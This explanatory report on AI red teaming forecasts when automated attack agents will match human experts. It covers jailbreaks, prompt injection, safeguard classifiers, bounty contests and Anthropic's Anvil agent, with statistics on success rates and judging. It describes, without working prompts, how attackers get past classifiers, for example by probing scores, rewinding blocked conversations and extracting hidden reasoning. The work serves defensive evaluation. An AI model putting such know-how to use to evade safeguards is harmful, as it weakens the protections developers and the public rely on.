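# Forecasting when automated agents will match expert human red teamers

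## What red teamers do and how an attack agent works

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. It comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the intruder against its own organisation's network. AI developers borrowed the term for tests of their models and at first used it loosely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviewed industry cases and the research literature, and reported significant open questions about what AI red teaming meant and how it related to the older practice.

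People have done most of this work by hand, and it is slow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says attackers may probe a released model for weeks or months, while its developer has hours or days to test it before release. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), this is why the company built an attack agent, an AI system that plans, tries and revises attacks with little or no human direction. How soon such agents match human experts therefore affects how well a developer can test a model in the time available.

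### Three kinds of work

Language models refuse some requests, such as for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model help anyway. Many developers add safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones, so a jailbreak may have to get past several layers. Red teamers most value a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests. These can be very hard to find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, despite more than 1,700 hours of human attacks on one set of safeguards.

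A prompt injection is an instruction that an AI agent wrongly obeys, often hidden in material the agent is reading. It works because language models often fail to separate their user's instructions from that material, which includes text from strangers when the agent reads email or browses the web. The user is usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a typical jailbreak. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scammer's message that causes an email-summarising assistant to show the user a malicious link.

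Breaking into software and networks is the oldest of the three. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, writes that Google's red teams exist to prepare an organisation for real attackers. Their exercises follow the stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to a first foothold to movement between machines. Related work involves searching for unknown flaws in the software itself, and AI already does some of this at a high level. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attack chains that an unreleased model produced against widely used products, including Chrome, Safari and Linux.

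One product can need all three kinds of test. Microsoft's red team, for instance, examined an AI service for processing video and found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources, a classic software flaw unrelated to the model. The kinds differ in how easily testers can tell whether an attack worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can usually reproduce and explain a conventional software vulnerability and rate its severity without much dispute. Harmful text is harder to assess because the same prompt may produce it on one run and not on the next, and reasonable people can disagree about how harmful it is.

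### Who does it and what experts bring

Large AI developers have their own red teams. Microsoft set up its team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes an in-house group that stress-tests AI systems to learn the full extent of what they can do, especially in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems.

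Outsiders do much of the remaining red teaming. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list individual specialists, academic groups, firms that sell red teaming, and public contests as sources of outside testing. They value outsiders partly because their independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, but note that secrecy or legal constraints sometimes make an internal team the only practical choice. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report, bring in a wider group of people. Anthropic ran one with the bounty company HackerOne to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet deployed.

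Government institutes also do red teaming, sometimes with better access than bounty hunters get. Anthropic gave testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute direct access to its classifiers' scores, which they could use to refine their attacks. Such access complicates comparisons between human and automated red teamers, because a tester who sees a score after each attempt has an easier job than one who sees only a refusal.

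Red teamers have to decide what to look for before they write attacks. Microsoft's team starts with the harm a product could do in use and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it, since the same model is a much smaller risk as a writing assistant than as a summariser of patient records. Testers also find failures that nobody had thought to look for. When outsiders tested the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model would occasionally imitate the user's voice without being asked.

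Experts also invent attacks, and the most damaging ones often combine several weaknesses in a system. In one Microsoft operation, the testers wrote prompt injections by hand and chained them to extract private user data, which required them to understand the whole application, not just the model inside it.

Someone must then judge the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could reliably recognise simple problems such as hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, where the team turned to specialists. Anthropic estimated that specialists in a dangerous field and specialists in language models would together need at least 100 hours with a model to establish what it could do. There is still no common scale for severity, though in 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one for jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners.

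### The loop of attacker, target and judge

An attack agent works by repeating a short cycle. Suppose a company wants to know whether its email assistant could leak a confidential file.

1. A person sets the goal and the rules. The rules state what the attacker controls, for example the body of one incoming message, and what counts as success, here the file leaving the company.
2. The agent composes an attempt and sends it to the target, which is the model, agent, safeguard or network under attack.
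3. The target responds. It may ignore the planted instruction, obey part of it or obey all of it, or a classifier may block the exchange.
4. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded and how serious the result is. The judge can be a person, another model or a simple program.
5. The agent reads the response and the verdict, revises its approach and tries again, until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

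Human red teamers go through much the same cycle, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Software can run the cycle faster and in many copies at once. Anthropic's system, Anvil, runs independent Claude sessions in parallel against the same target.

An attack that rarely works becomes dangerous when it is repeated many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write half a million questions for a chatbot, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. At that rate, 20 questions give about a 53% chance of at least one failure, and 100 questions give about 98%. "Attack success rate" can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works, and the two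 can differ greatly for the same attacker.

The judge limits what the loop can find. Perez and colleagues used a classifier to detect offensive replies and warned that it could raise false alarms or miss failures. Missed failures are worse because they don't appear in the results, while a reviewer can correct a false alarm at the expense of some wasted time. An agent that revises its attacks and keeps whatever the judge rewards may also collect the judge's mistakes. These problems are smaller in hacking tasks. In ExploitGym, a set of tasks built on past flaws in open-source software, the attacker has to read a protected marker, and a program can check whether it did.

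Developers have three ways to strengthen an attack agent. The first is to give it a more capable model and change nothing else. Anthropic found that Anvil generally broke through the safeguards of more targets when it ran on a stronger Claude model, according to 智东西. This method is the most important of the three for a forecast, because it lets attack agents improve along with general-purpose models even when nobody is working on red teaming. However, the attacking model's own safeguards can be an obstacle for anyone without a developer's access. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked up to 97% of the model's sessions.

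A developer can also train the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attacks and so makes it more likely to repeat what worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained this way, which the company used to find prompt injections against its browser agent. OpenAI later trained the attacker and defenders together, a method called self-play, so that the attacker faced stronger defenders as it improved.

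The remaining option is memory, without which an agent starts every session from scratch. A strategy library is a store of past attacks, methods or lessons that the agent consults and adds to, so it can avoid rediscovering some of them. One such library cut an Anvil evaluation from about a day to three hours.

### History: from manual testing to automated search

Early tests of language models relied on people to type the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) collected roughly 40,000 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters and sorted them by hand into clusters of similar harms. It left a planned systematic comparison with automated methods for later work.

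Perez and colleagues had by then built the automated version. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The attacker did not revise its approach within a conversation, so it was not yet an attack agent in the present sense, but the system did contain early forms of two of the methods above. In one variant, the researchers gave the attacker examples of questions that had already worked, which served as a crude memory. In another, they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which raised the share of offensive answers from 3.7% to over 40%.

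Training made the attacker's questions less varied. In the most successful version, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept repeating one pattern that worked. A milder setting was less successful but produced more varied questions, which were about as difficult and diverse as 2,598 questions written by paid human adversaries. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the trained attackers, which suggested that each method exposed failures the other missed. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing.

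Lack of variety was still the main complaint two years later. In November 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) said that automated attackers were good at producing many examples but tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that failed. OpenAI proposed a remedy in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Its attacker generated attacks one after another, taking earlier attempts into account, and earned a reward for attacks that succeeded and differed from the earlier ones. The researchers applied it to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

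At the time, OpenAI saw human and automated red teaming as complementary. For the image generator DALL-E 3, human testers explored freely and found gaps, for instance in how the system handled images likely to spread misinformation. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system now refused or rewrote the bad requests. This turned the testers' findings into a test that the company could repeat with little effort. Ahmad and colleagues expected automation to let people spend their time where it was most valuable. They also expected the human work to get harder, since judging a more capable model takes more knowledge.

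Microsoft's red team worked in a similar way. Its open-source tool PyRIT could generate prompts, run known attack strategies and score the answers, which let the team move from fully manual probing to testing with automated support. But in January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues argued that such tools should not be used to remove people from the process, because human judgement is needed to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm.

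These accounts of what automation could not do are now out of date, at least for inventing attacks. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its trained attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt-injection test, compared with 13% for people. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an automated system that matched or beat the best bug-bounty jailbreak in all 24 comparisons. In both tests the company had already chosen the targets and goals, so neither measured whether a machine can decide what is worth attacking. A trained attacker had also matched paid people on one narrow measure as early as 2022, but this did not make human red teamers redundant. A forecast of when agents will match experts means little unless the forecaster specifies which experts, which task, and how much time and money each side has.

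## Deciding what counts as matching a human expert

A forecast that agents will match human red teamers by June 2027 is too vague to check, because two people could look at the same results that month and disagree about whether it had come true. To make it checkable, the forecaster must specify six things: which humans the agent must match; which target both sides attack; what access they have; what limits they have on time, queries and money; what the score measures; and who judges.

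Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that leaving such choices open can lead to invalid comparisons. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity that depends on the definition of success, the range of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. They found well-cited red-teaming studies that compare rates estimating different quantities, which is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a tester can change the measured rate a great deal without changing the model, by altering the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker or the sampling.

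### Humans, target and access

Human red teamers vary widely in skill. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week-long contest in February 2025, in which 339 people tried to get a Claude model through eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams won money, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. An agent that won nothing would have matched the median entrant. It would have needed a universal jailbreak to match the best team, and results as good as everyone's combined to match the pooled crowd.

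Agents can pass these marks at quite different times. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude often placed in the top quarter of entrants in hacking contests meant for people, but lagged behind the best teams on the hardest challenges. At that point a forecaster could have defended saying that AI matched human hackers or that it didn't.

Contest entrants are also a weaker standard than professionals. In an earlier Anthropic bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, or about 16 hours each. Forecasters should therefore state how long the human red teamers worked and whether they could use AI tools.

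Fixing the target means specifying both the version of the system and the goals of the attack. Safeguards alone make a large difference. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's agent Anvil needed up to 28 times as many messages for hacking tasks with safeguards switched on. Poorly chosen goals can make a test too easy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which the tested models had complied between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. An amateur and an expert would both do well on such requests, so parity there would mean little, as it would on a test that both sides fail completely.

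Access is easy to overlook because published results rarely include it. A developer can give its own agent the kind of classifier scores that Anthropic showed to government testers. Anvil had tools for probing classifier scores that the company's previous automated system lacked, and on similar budgets it completed 118 of 124 hacking tasks, compared with 75 for the older system. Anvil also had better tools for exploring complex strategies, so access to classifier scores accounts for only part of the gain, and how much is unknown.

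A comparison can still be useful when access is unequal. A developer that wants to find flaws before outsiders do should give its agent every advantage it can. But if that agent then beats bounty hunters who saw only refusals, the result is weak evidence about which side is more skilled.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

The number of attempts alone can determine whether an agent matches a human expert. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose *p* is 0.20 for the expert and 0.01 for the agent. With 10 attempts each, the expert succeeds 89% of the time and the agent 10%. With 500 attempts, the agent succeeds 99% of the time. It passes the expert's 10-attempt success rate at the 223rd attempt, although the expert is still twenty times as likely to succeed on any single attempt.

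The answer changes again when the limit is money. On average the person needs five attempts for a first success and the agent needs 100, so the agent is cheaper if each of its attempts costs less than a twentieth as much as each of the person's. The formula also applies to crowds. If 300 people independently look for the same flaw and each has a 1% chance of finding it, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them does.

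Short tests can miss an attacker that rarely succeeds but can keep trying. The agent in the example would fail all 10 tries about 90% of the time, and a tester might conclude that it had no ability. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 independent trials to bring the chance of seeing no successes from an agent that succeeds 1% of the time below 5%.

Researchers have compared attackers as equals even when some were allowed far more attempts than others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another against the same model. The first method could pick the best of 392 responses per request, while the second had only one. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues simply asked an older model each harmful question up to 50 times and got an answer to 83% of the questions. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaking methods had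 scored 88% on that model under a slightly different judge.

Real attempts are not independent, however, partly because some scenarios are much harder than others, so the formula is a poor guide to large budgets. Suppose the agent's 1% average comes from succeeding on 20% of tries in one scenario out of 20 and never succeeding in the other 19. After 500 tries at each scenario, it will have broken 5% of them, whereas the formula predicts 99%. Any such variation in difficulty makes the formula overestimate success when a forecaster applies it to an average success rate.

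Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this variation in an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests, under many settings of output randomness. The average chance of success on one try stayed near 20% in most settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the output became more random, because more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. Two attackers with the same average success rate on one try could therefore succeed on very different shares of requests after many tries.

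For a single request with a fixed *p*, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average success rate over many requests improves more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines earlier findings that this average follows a power law for both mathematics problems and jailbreaks, roughly −ln(success rate) = *a* × *k*^(−*b*), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreaks follow a clean power law, and attributes the curve's shape to how widely single-try success rates vary between prompts. A forecaster who extrapolates from 100 attempts to 1,000 is therefore guessing about the hardest requests, because few of them succeed in the first 100 attempts.

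Attempts also affect each other. An agent that learns from refusals may be better on its fiftieth try than on its first, and so may a person. An agent that keeps returning to one idea gains little from more attempts, like the trained attacker of 2022 that put "invisible" in most of its questions. If the defender notices the early attempts and blocks the account, later attempts are useless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. It's safer to measure both agents and people at several budgets than to calculate the result at one budget from the result at another.

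### Measures and judges

A success rate counts every success equally, so a test also needs a rule for what counts as a success. In the bounty with 183 participants, Anthropic set ten forbidden questions and recognised a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. A participant who got nine answers scored the same as one who got none. Severity scores would distinguish these results if developers had a common scale for them.

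One side's attacks can be more novel while the other's are more severe. In its biology tests, Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the human and Anvil attacks into 54 kinds of strategy. According to 智东西, both sides used 30 of them, people alone used 18, and Anvil alone used 6, even though Anvil's best jailbreaks were nearly always more severe. The counts are rough because they depend on the samples and on how finely Claude divided them. They are still a reason to doubt that an agent that beats people on severity can replace them.

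The definition of success can change a human baseline just as much. In a separate hacking test, expert teams reported 11 successes in 22 combinations of task and model. Anthropic disallowed 9 because its rules required the protected target model to carry out every step, and the teams had used less protected models to write or run some of the attack code. That rule is sensible for measuring one model's safeguards, but a criminal could also use less protected models, so the count of 11 may better reflect what experts can do in practice.

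Finally, the result depends on who or what applies the definition. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives an extreme case, in which one set of responses scored 100% under a check that looked only for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model assessed the answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a stricter procedure, sending every apparent success to a panel of three judge models for a majority vote. When people are compared with agents, a judge may also make more mistakes on one side's style of attack than on the other's, so judges should at least not know which side they are scoring.

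### A dated goal that came due

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. On 19 February 2026, it set the goal of a method for finding jailbreaks that "outperforms the collective contributions from the hundreds of participants in our bug bounty". It had "moderate confidence" of meeting this goal by the target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic kept the same goal and date in the version it published in May, then declared the goal complete as of 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

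The red-teaming goal in Anthropic's roadmap is about as close as the field has come to a public, checkable forecast of parity, though it was partly a plan, since Anthropic controlled how much effort it put in. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the roadmap as plans that were fully subject to change. Anthropic did move a security goal on the same list from 15 May to 30 September. It recorded the change publicly, so an outsider would at least have been able to see if the red-teaming deadline slipped.

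The goal was fairly clear on two of the six choices. The humans were the pooled bounty participants, and the target was the set of classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. It left access and budgets open. For the measure and the judge, Anthropic promised to report whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. The wording was also inconsistent about ties. The detailed version of the goal was a method that "matches or exceeds" the participants' collective abilities, but findings equal to the bounty's would not be more substantial.

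"More substantial in aggregate" has several reasonable readings. Anthropic compared the best jailbreak from each side for each of eight questions on three generations of classifier, and its system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. This standard is demanding in one respect, because it measured the system against the best person in the crowd on each question. But "in aggregate" could also refer to the variety of weaknesses found, and people were ahead on the number of strategies. A third reading, the total number of working jailbreaks, would favour whichever side made more attempts.

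The comparison was also narrower than the goal. It covered only biological classifiers, and it measured participants' submissions, which depend on hours worked and potential earnings as well as ability. In one biology bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. More hours or larger prizes might have produced better human entries.

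Anthropic owned the target, built the attacker, ran the bounty, wrote the criterion and decided that the criterion had been met. It announced the result on 19 October but did not publish the detailed account until November. The margin is somewhat reassuring, because people would come out ahead only if at least 12 of the 23 wins had been misjudged. Random mistakes are unlikely to account for that many errors, but a severity scale that happened to suit machine-written attacks could. A forecaster can reasonably count the goal as met for the severity of jailbreaks against biological classifiers and leave the broader claim about collective ability open.

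### Five versions of the question

The versions below are ordered from easiest to hardest. In each, the agent receives instructions at the start and no human help afterwards, and it matches the people if it scores at least as high as they do.

1. Median professional. An agent succeeds in at least as many of 100 set scenarios as the median paid red teamer. Both have an ordinary user's access. The professional gets an hour per scenario, and the agent may make as many attempts in that hour as the professional's fee would buy. One confirmed success is enough for a scenario, and a program or a written rule fixed beforehand decides.
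2. Bounty crowd. Against a developer's production safeguards, an agent finds a jailbreak at least as severe as the best bounty submission on every question. The bounty runs for several weeks with an ordinary user's access. The agent gets two days, the developer's own access and no limit on queries or money. The developer judges severity.
3. Best experts on equal terms. An agent matches the best of at least ten expert teams on 100 scenarios that neither side has seen. Everyone gets the same access and tools, the same spending limit and one month. The score is the number of scenarios in which an attack reaches a severity level fixed in advance, and outside judges assess the attacks without knowing who made them.
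4. New weaknesses. An agent and a crowd of at least 100 paid participants attack the same newly released system for a month, with the same access and the same total budget. Outside experts, again without knowing who found what, sort the serious findings into distinct methods. The agent must find at least as many methods that the people missed as the people find that it missed.
5. The whole job. An agent and a leading company's own red team each examine ten new products or networks, with four weeks and the same budget for each. Both get the access that the owner would give its own staff, but no list of goals, so they must decide what is worth attacking. An outside panel confirms the weaknesses without knowing their source and adds up their severity on a scale fixed in advance.

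Anthropic's October result meets the bounty-crowd version for its biological classifiers. It would have failed the new-weaknesses version even if the rest of that test had followed the rules above, because the published counts show 6 strategies unique to the agent and 18 unique to people.

In the versions with 100 scenarios, a narrow win may be due to chance, since two equally good attackers who each succeed about half the time, with unrelated results, can easily differ by 10 percentage points. The first three versions also need separate forecasts for jailbreaks, prompt injection and network intrusion wherever the test applies, because an agent may be ahead in one kind of work and behind in another. How far down the list a forecaster needs to go depends on the decision. A developer choosing how to test a model before release may need only the bounty-crowd version, while one thinking of disbanding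 its human red team needs a forecast for the last version.

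## Comparing agents and people at finding jailbreaks

The best evidence that agents have caught up with people at jailbreaking comes from Anthropic's 2026 tests of Anvil. Earlier results had also suggested this, but people and machines had rarely worked on the same task under the same conditions.

### Earlier comparisons

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of Crucible's language-model challenges. Automated approaches solved challenges 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. "Automated" covered scripts that people wrote to send many attempts, so the study mainly compares people who used such tools with people who didn't, and is weaker evidence about agents that plan their own attacks.

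The users also chose whether to automate, and only 5.2% of them, or about 87 people, did. Someone who can write an attack script probably knows more about the subject than the average visitor to a practice site, and may persist for longer. That difference could explain the whole gap. Suppose skilled users solve 75% of the challenges they try and everyone else solves 45%, whichever method they use. If four in five of the automators are skilled, but only one in ten of the others, the automators will solve 69% and the others 48%, even though automation made no difference. To separate skill from method, researchers would have to assign the method at random or have the same people try both. Automation also wasn't better on every measure, since people working by hand were often about five times as fast when they succeeded.

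People have a longer record of attacking Anthropic's classifiers, and they have mostly failed. None of the 183 active participants in a two-month bounty, which Anthropic described in February 2025, found a universal jailbreak. Attackers did better in the public contest that followed. Besides the one universal jailbreak, HackerOne counted one borderline case and two teams that passed all eight levels with several separate jailbreaks. The four teams shared $55,000. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported in June 2026 that more than 1,000 hours of red teaming on the new model Claude Fable 5 had produced a handful of successful jailbreaks.

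| Reported | Target | Effort | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prototype classifiers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Public demonstration | 339 people, one week | One universal jailbreak, one borderline | HackerOne |
| January 2026 | Improved classifiers | Over 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak | *Constitutional Classifiers++* |
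| June 2026 | Safeguards on Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | A handful of jailbreaks | SC Media |
| November 2026 | Biology classifiers | 430 hours | Severe jailbreak for one of eight questions | 智东西 |
| November 2026 | Hacking safeguards on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Two expert teams, over 225 hours | No universal jailbreak | 智东西 |

These rows do not form a trend, because the targets and the definitions of success differ. But a long run of failures puts an upper bound on how often people succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no universal jailbreaks in 1,700 hours of testing. If testers find them at a constant rate, that rate is below about one per 570 hours with 95% confidence, since e^(−1,700/570) is about 0.05.

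Automated attackers had already broken some strong safeguards before Anthropic announced its results with Anvil. In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an automated attack had succeeded against Anthropic classifiers that people had fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours of attempts. Franco (2026) ran an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful goals against two Claude models and obtained 1,620 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. The attacking model usually needed only one or two rounds of revision and had no help from a human expert. Neither test gave people the same goals and limits as the machine, so a good human tester might have found as many jailbreaks with the same effort.

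Anthropic's automated attacks still looked weak in June 2026. SC Media reported that they succeeded in 5.4% of attempts to make Fable 5 carry out hacking tasks, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Each attempt ran for up to 400 turns, and the attacker could rewind the conversation when the model blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic ones. A forecaster relying on these figures would probably have predicted parity much later than Anthropic reported it.

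### Anvil against the biology bounties

Anthropic published its account of Anvil in mid-November 2026. According to 智东西, the company developed the system from an earlier tool called Investigator Agent. Researchers can give Anvil's Claude sessions starting strategies, but the system depends mainly on Claude's own reasoning to find a path over many turns. Older automated tools relied more on fixed procedures.

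In Anthropic's roadmap test, the system Anvil won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Each comparison was between the best jailbreaks from Anvil and from people for the same bounty question and classifier generation. The human entries came from bounties that Anthropic ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

Comparing only the best jailbreaks favours whichever side makes more attempts, but Anvil also did better when Anthropic accounted for this. 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average than the human ones at the same number of requests. Making more attempts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

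People submitted only a few candidate universal jailbreaks in the latest bounty. Anthropic compared the best two with three from Anvil, and Anvil's were more dangerous both on average and in the worst case. Five jailbreaks are a small sample, although the human pair had the advantage of being the best submissions.

The gap was narrower where both sides used the same kind of method. Claude identified 30 strategies that appeared in both the human and the Anvil attacks, and Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of them, a much less lopsided result than 23 of 24. This is still evidence that Anvil had an advantage, because it would win 21 or more about 2% of the time if the two sides were equally good at every strategy and the results were independent.

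The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. This may be because people tried a wider range of ideas while the agent developed its promising ones further. Many of the human strategies scored low, so some of that extra variety may have had little practical use.

### How much 23 wins out of 24 can prove

Each question appears three times, so the 23 untied comparisons are not independent. A method that works against one generation of classifier may also work against the next, and a question on which people submitted nothing good is easy to win all three times. The probability of winning all 23 by chance is therefore probably higher than the 1 in 2²³, or about one in 8.4 million, that independent coin tosses would give.

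Treating each question as one trial is more cautious. Anvil came out ahead on all eight, because the question with the tie also had two wins. The probability of eight wins by chance is 1/2⁸, or about 0.4%. The true probability is probably between the two calculated values. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is 24 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. This gives 24 trials when ρ is 0, 12 when it is 0.5 and 8 when it is 1. Even eight may be too many, since the questions share the same subject, crowd of people, agent and judge.

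All these calculations assume that equally skilled sides would each have an even chance of winning. Unequal conditions break that assumption. If both sides draw their attacks from the same spread of severities but one makes ten times as many attempts, its best attack will beat the other side's best on any one question with probability 10/11, and it will win all eight questions 47% of the time.

A judge can bias the result in the same way. If a severity scale suits machine-written attacks, so that the agent wins 80% of contests between equally good attacks, the agent will win all eight questions about 17% of the time. Adding questions would not help, because the same bias would affect each new one and the result would only look more certain. The figures at equal numbers of requests partly address the concern about the number of attempts, but they do not correct for differences in access or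 errors by the judge.

### Making protected models carry out hacking tasks

Anthropic ran another comparison in which the attacker had to get a protected model to complete a whole hacking task in a simulated environment. This is harder in one respect than the biology test, where a single dangerous answer can be enough, because the model must carry out many steps without triggering its classifiers.

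The tasks came from four benchmarks, two of them internal to Anthropic. The hardest were the 41 tasks in ExploitBench V8, one of the other two benchmarks, which are based on past flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages to get the protected Opus 5 to complete one of these. Across the four benchmarks, most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. Even with the safeguards on, Anvil completed the great majority of the tasks.

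According to 智东西, two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. The direct comparison with experts covered six tasks on four model endpoints. The experts reported 11 successes in this test, but Anthropic accepted only two. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations of task and endpoint, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to reach its first success in each. It also completed the other ExploitBench and Firefox tasks on which the experts had failed.

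Anthropic did not count attacks that relied on less protected models, which affects the size of this gap more than its direction. The experts succeeded in 9% of the combinations they attempted by Anthropic's count and 50% by their own. They might have done better if they had planned around this rule from the start, because they would not have spent time on attacks that did not count.

The 24 combinations also come from only six tasks, so they are no more independent than the biology pairs. If the same two teams did all this work, they are too few to represent the best human experts, so the test does not settle the forecasting question for that group.

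### Hidden reasoning and the 435 requests

According to the headline of 智东西's article, Anvil needed only 1/235 as many requests as people to find a serious flaw. The figure comes from a test in which attackers tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, the text it produces before its answer and that Anthropic does not show to users. Anthropic set the model tasks in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers scored each leak for completeness and counted it as substantial if it scored above a set threshold. Anvil obtained its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200 requests and more than 27 hours.

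Those two human figures work out to about one request a second. Nobody types that fast, so the experts almost certainly used software to send requests. Someone with a script can send more requests with little extra work, so the number of requests is a poor measure of human effort. A forecaster can learn more from the test about how efficiently each side searched than about how much expert labour an agent can replace.

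The time to a first success, measured in requests, is also noisy. If each side succeeds at a constant rate per request and requests are independent, a single first success from each side gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates that runs from 235/39 to 235 × 39, or from about 6 to about 9,200. The factor of 39 comes from the distribution of the ratio of two such waiting times. Under these assumptions, Anvil is clearly more efficient, but how much more is very uncertain.

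Anvil's coverage is better evidence because it does not depend on one lucky or unlucky success. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks after as many requests as the experts needed to get their first leak. In total, it sent about 132,000 requests in roughly 649 sessions, while the experts sent about 2.04 million requests. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe. Anthropic therefore attributes Anvil's advantage here to efficiency and scale, but in biology it also claims greater severity.

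The company also uses Anvil to measure its defences. As the classifiers improved, the number of requests it took for half of Anvil's sessions to produce a substantial leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. The classifiers' failure rate on a fixed set of attacks fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1.

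This check is useful but not strong. It is useful because an attack agent that exploited only the quirks of a test would be a poor guide to what outsiders can do. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it introduced other protections over the same period, so it cannot attribute the whole fall in real attacks to Anvil. When defences improve generally, several measures of them tend to improve together, even if one is a poor predictor of the others.

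### Explanations other than skill

Besides having access to classifier scores, Anvil benefits from Anthropic knowing its own safeguards better than any bounty hunter does. Anthropic has said that deeper access makes government red teamers more effective, so the same is probably true of its agent. The company could measure the effect by running Anvil on the same questions with only an ordinary user's access. If Anvil still beat the best human entries, unequal access would no longer be a serious objection. Franco's results make some success under those conditions plausible, although they include no human baseline.

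Anvil also attacks with a Claude model whose own safeguards are off, while a bounty hunter who asks a public model for help may get refusals.

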